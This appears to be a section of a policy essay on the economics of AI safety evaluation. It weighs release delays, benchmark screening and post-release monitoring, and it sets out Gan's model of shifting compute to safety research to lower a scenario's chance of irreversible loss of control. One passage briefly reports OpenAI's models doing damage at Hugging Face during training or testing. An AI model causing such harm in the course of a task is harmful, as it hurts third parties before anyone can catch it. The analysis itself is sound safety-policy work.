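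The argument for faster release is sometimes strong, since a medical model that helps patients can't help them while it is in testing. But the developer has to show that the model helps. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people with access to a language model identified relevant conditions less often than the control group, so those users would have lost little from a delay. The developer can also avoid much of the delay by testing during training.

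Some models need less testing because they are no more dangerous than existing ones. Microsoft first runs benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering, then runs deeper tests only on models that show frontier capabilities. The Code lets developers skip outside evaluation for a model that scores no higher than an accepted reference model on relevant benchmarks, presents no new kind of risk and has no known difference that would make it more dangerous.

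Screening can save a lot of money. If ten models each take a $200,000 basic test and only two go on to a $15 million evaluation, the total is $32 million instead of $150 million. But the basic test has to be accurate. Suppose each model has the 5% chance of a $2 billion defect from the earlier example, and the basic test wrongly clears 10% of the defective ones. The expected loss across the ten models rises by $95 million, which offsets most of the $118 million saved. Screening makes more sense for models that are clearly weaker than earlier ones, because they are less likely to have a new and serious defect.

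Monitoring after release can replace some tests too, particularly for rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, the developer needs about 300,000 test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one. At the clinicians' price of $86.67 each, reading them would cost $26 million. With a million real conversations a day, the failure would happen about ten times a day, and users or an automated monitor might report it within hours. Microsoft's listed protections include monitoring and releasing first to a small group of trusted users, which limits how many people a failure can hurt before the company finds it.

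If monitoring could stop the defect after a tenth of the damage, the expected loss in the original example would fall to $10 million and the best testing budget to $3.5 million. The developer would also have to pay for the monitoring. And real patients would be exposed to the defect before it was found, which is hard to justify for anything worse than a nuisance if an affordable test could have caught it.

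The argument for spending on monitoring instead of testing is weakest when the harm is irreversible. Monitoring can't recall published weights or take back instructions for a weapon. It may also start too late if a model does damage during training or testing, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. A developer can reasonably move money from testing to monitoring for failures that are frequent, minor and reversible, but has to look for rare, serious or irreversible ones before release.

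### Taking computing from customers or from research

Extra computing for safety has to come from either customers or research on more capable models. Gan's model of that choice starts with a company that gives 50% of its computing to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Over 18 months, the company goes from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. Gan takes this timing, and a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of control, from the AI Futures Project's worked example.

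A regulator then tries to lower that risk within two limits. No new capability can arrive more than a year late, and customers can lose only a set amount of service. In the main case, that amount is 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

Research stays on schedule if the extra computing comes from customers, but slows if it comes from research, though less than proportionally. Halving research's share of computing would extend the 18 months by about four months. The delay gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each new level of ability, but prolongs exposure to the risks of the current one. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed when capability research finishes.

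At the allocation Gan examines, computing taken from research reduces accumulated risk 25% more than the same amount taken from customers. Whether that is worth the delay depends on how many of research's chips could serve customers afterwards:

| Source of extra safety computing | Reduction in accumulated risk per unit of lost service |
|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed chips | 0.062 |
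| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 0.111 |

If customers can use all the freed chips, finishing on time is valuable to them, so it is cheaper to take computing from them now. If they can't use any, a delay costs them little, and research should give up some computing too. The funding threshold between the two cases is 63.5%. Research is the cheaper source if customers would get less than 63.5% of all computing once research is finished, and customers are the cheaper source if they would get more. (The 64% in Gan's comparison with Anthropic's accounts is a separate threshold, for the share of computing that capability research takes before it is finished.)

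In the main case, raising safety's share of computing from 5% to 14.8% by taking it from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. Giving safety more of its computing early lowers the chance further, to 51%. Safety then starts with more than a third of all computing, when models are weaker and customers lose less by giving it up, and its share returns to 5% about halfway through the growth in ability. If the initial risk is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

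Taking computing from research as well would lower the 51% by less than one percentage point. It would help more if the limit on lost services were higher. Once customers can lose more than about 30% of the services from those 18 months, it becomes better to take further safety computing from research than from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip.

Gan presents these figures as results of one scenario, not as forecasts, and changing some assumptions can reverse them. In the model, services are valued by the square root of their quantity and quality, so extra service is worth less to customers who already have a lot. If the value of extra service fell faster, research could be the cheaper source in every case. If it fell more slowly, customers could be the cheaper source even when they couldn't use any of the freed chips. The main case also assumes that the danger ends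 after the 18 months. In one version where it continues, a fixed allocation paid for by customers still leaves more than a 99% chance of catastrophe.

The model includes only one company and uses a deadline to represent its rivals. It also assumes that half of the usual progress in safety research needs no dedicated computing and that the rest has diminishing returns. As a result, doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If safety research also makes models more capable, a fixed allocation can work much worse.

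Evaluation doesn't appear separately in any of this. As in the proposals for minimum safety shares, safety research covers much more than testing, and some of it may be more useful than another test. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate, based on rough labels, that safety took about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026. If research took two thirds of the company's computing, safety's share of the total would be 4%, close to the model's starting share of 5%. We still wouldn't know how much of that 4% went to evaluation.
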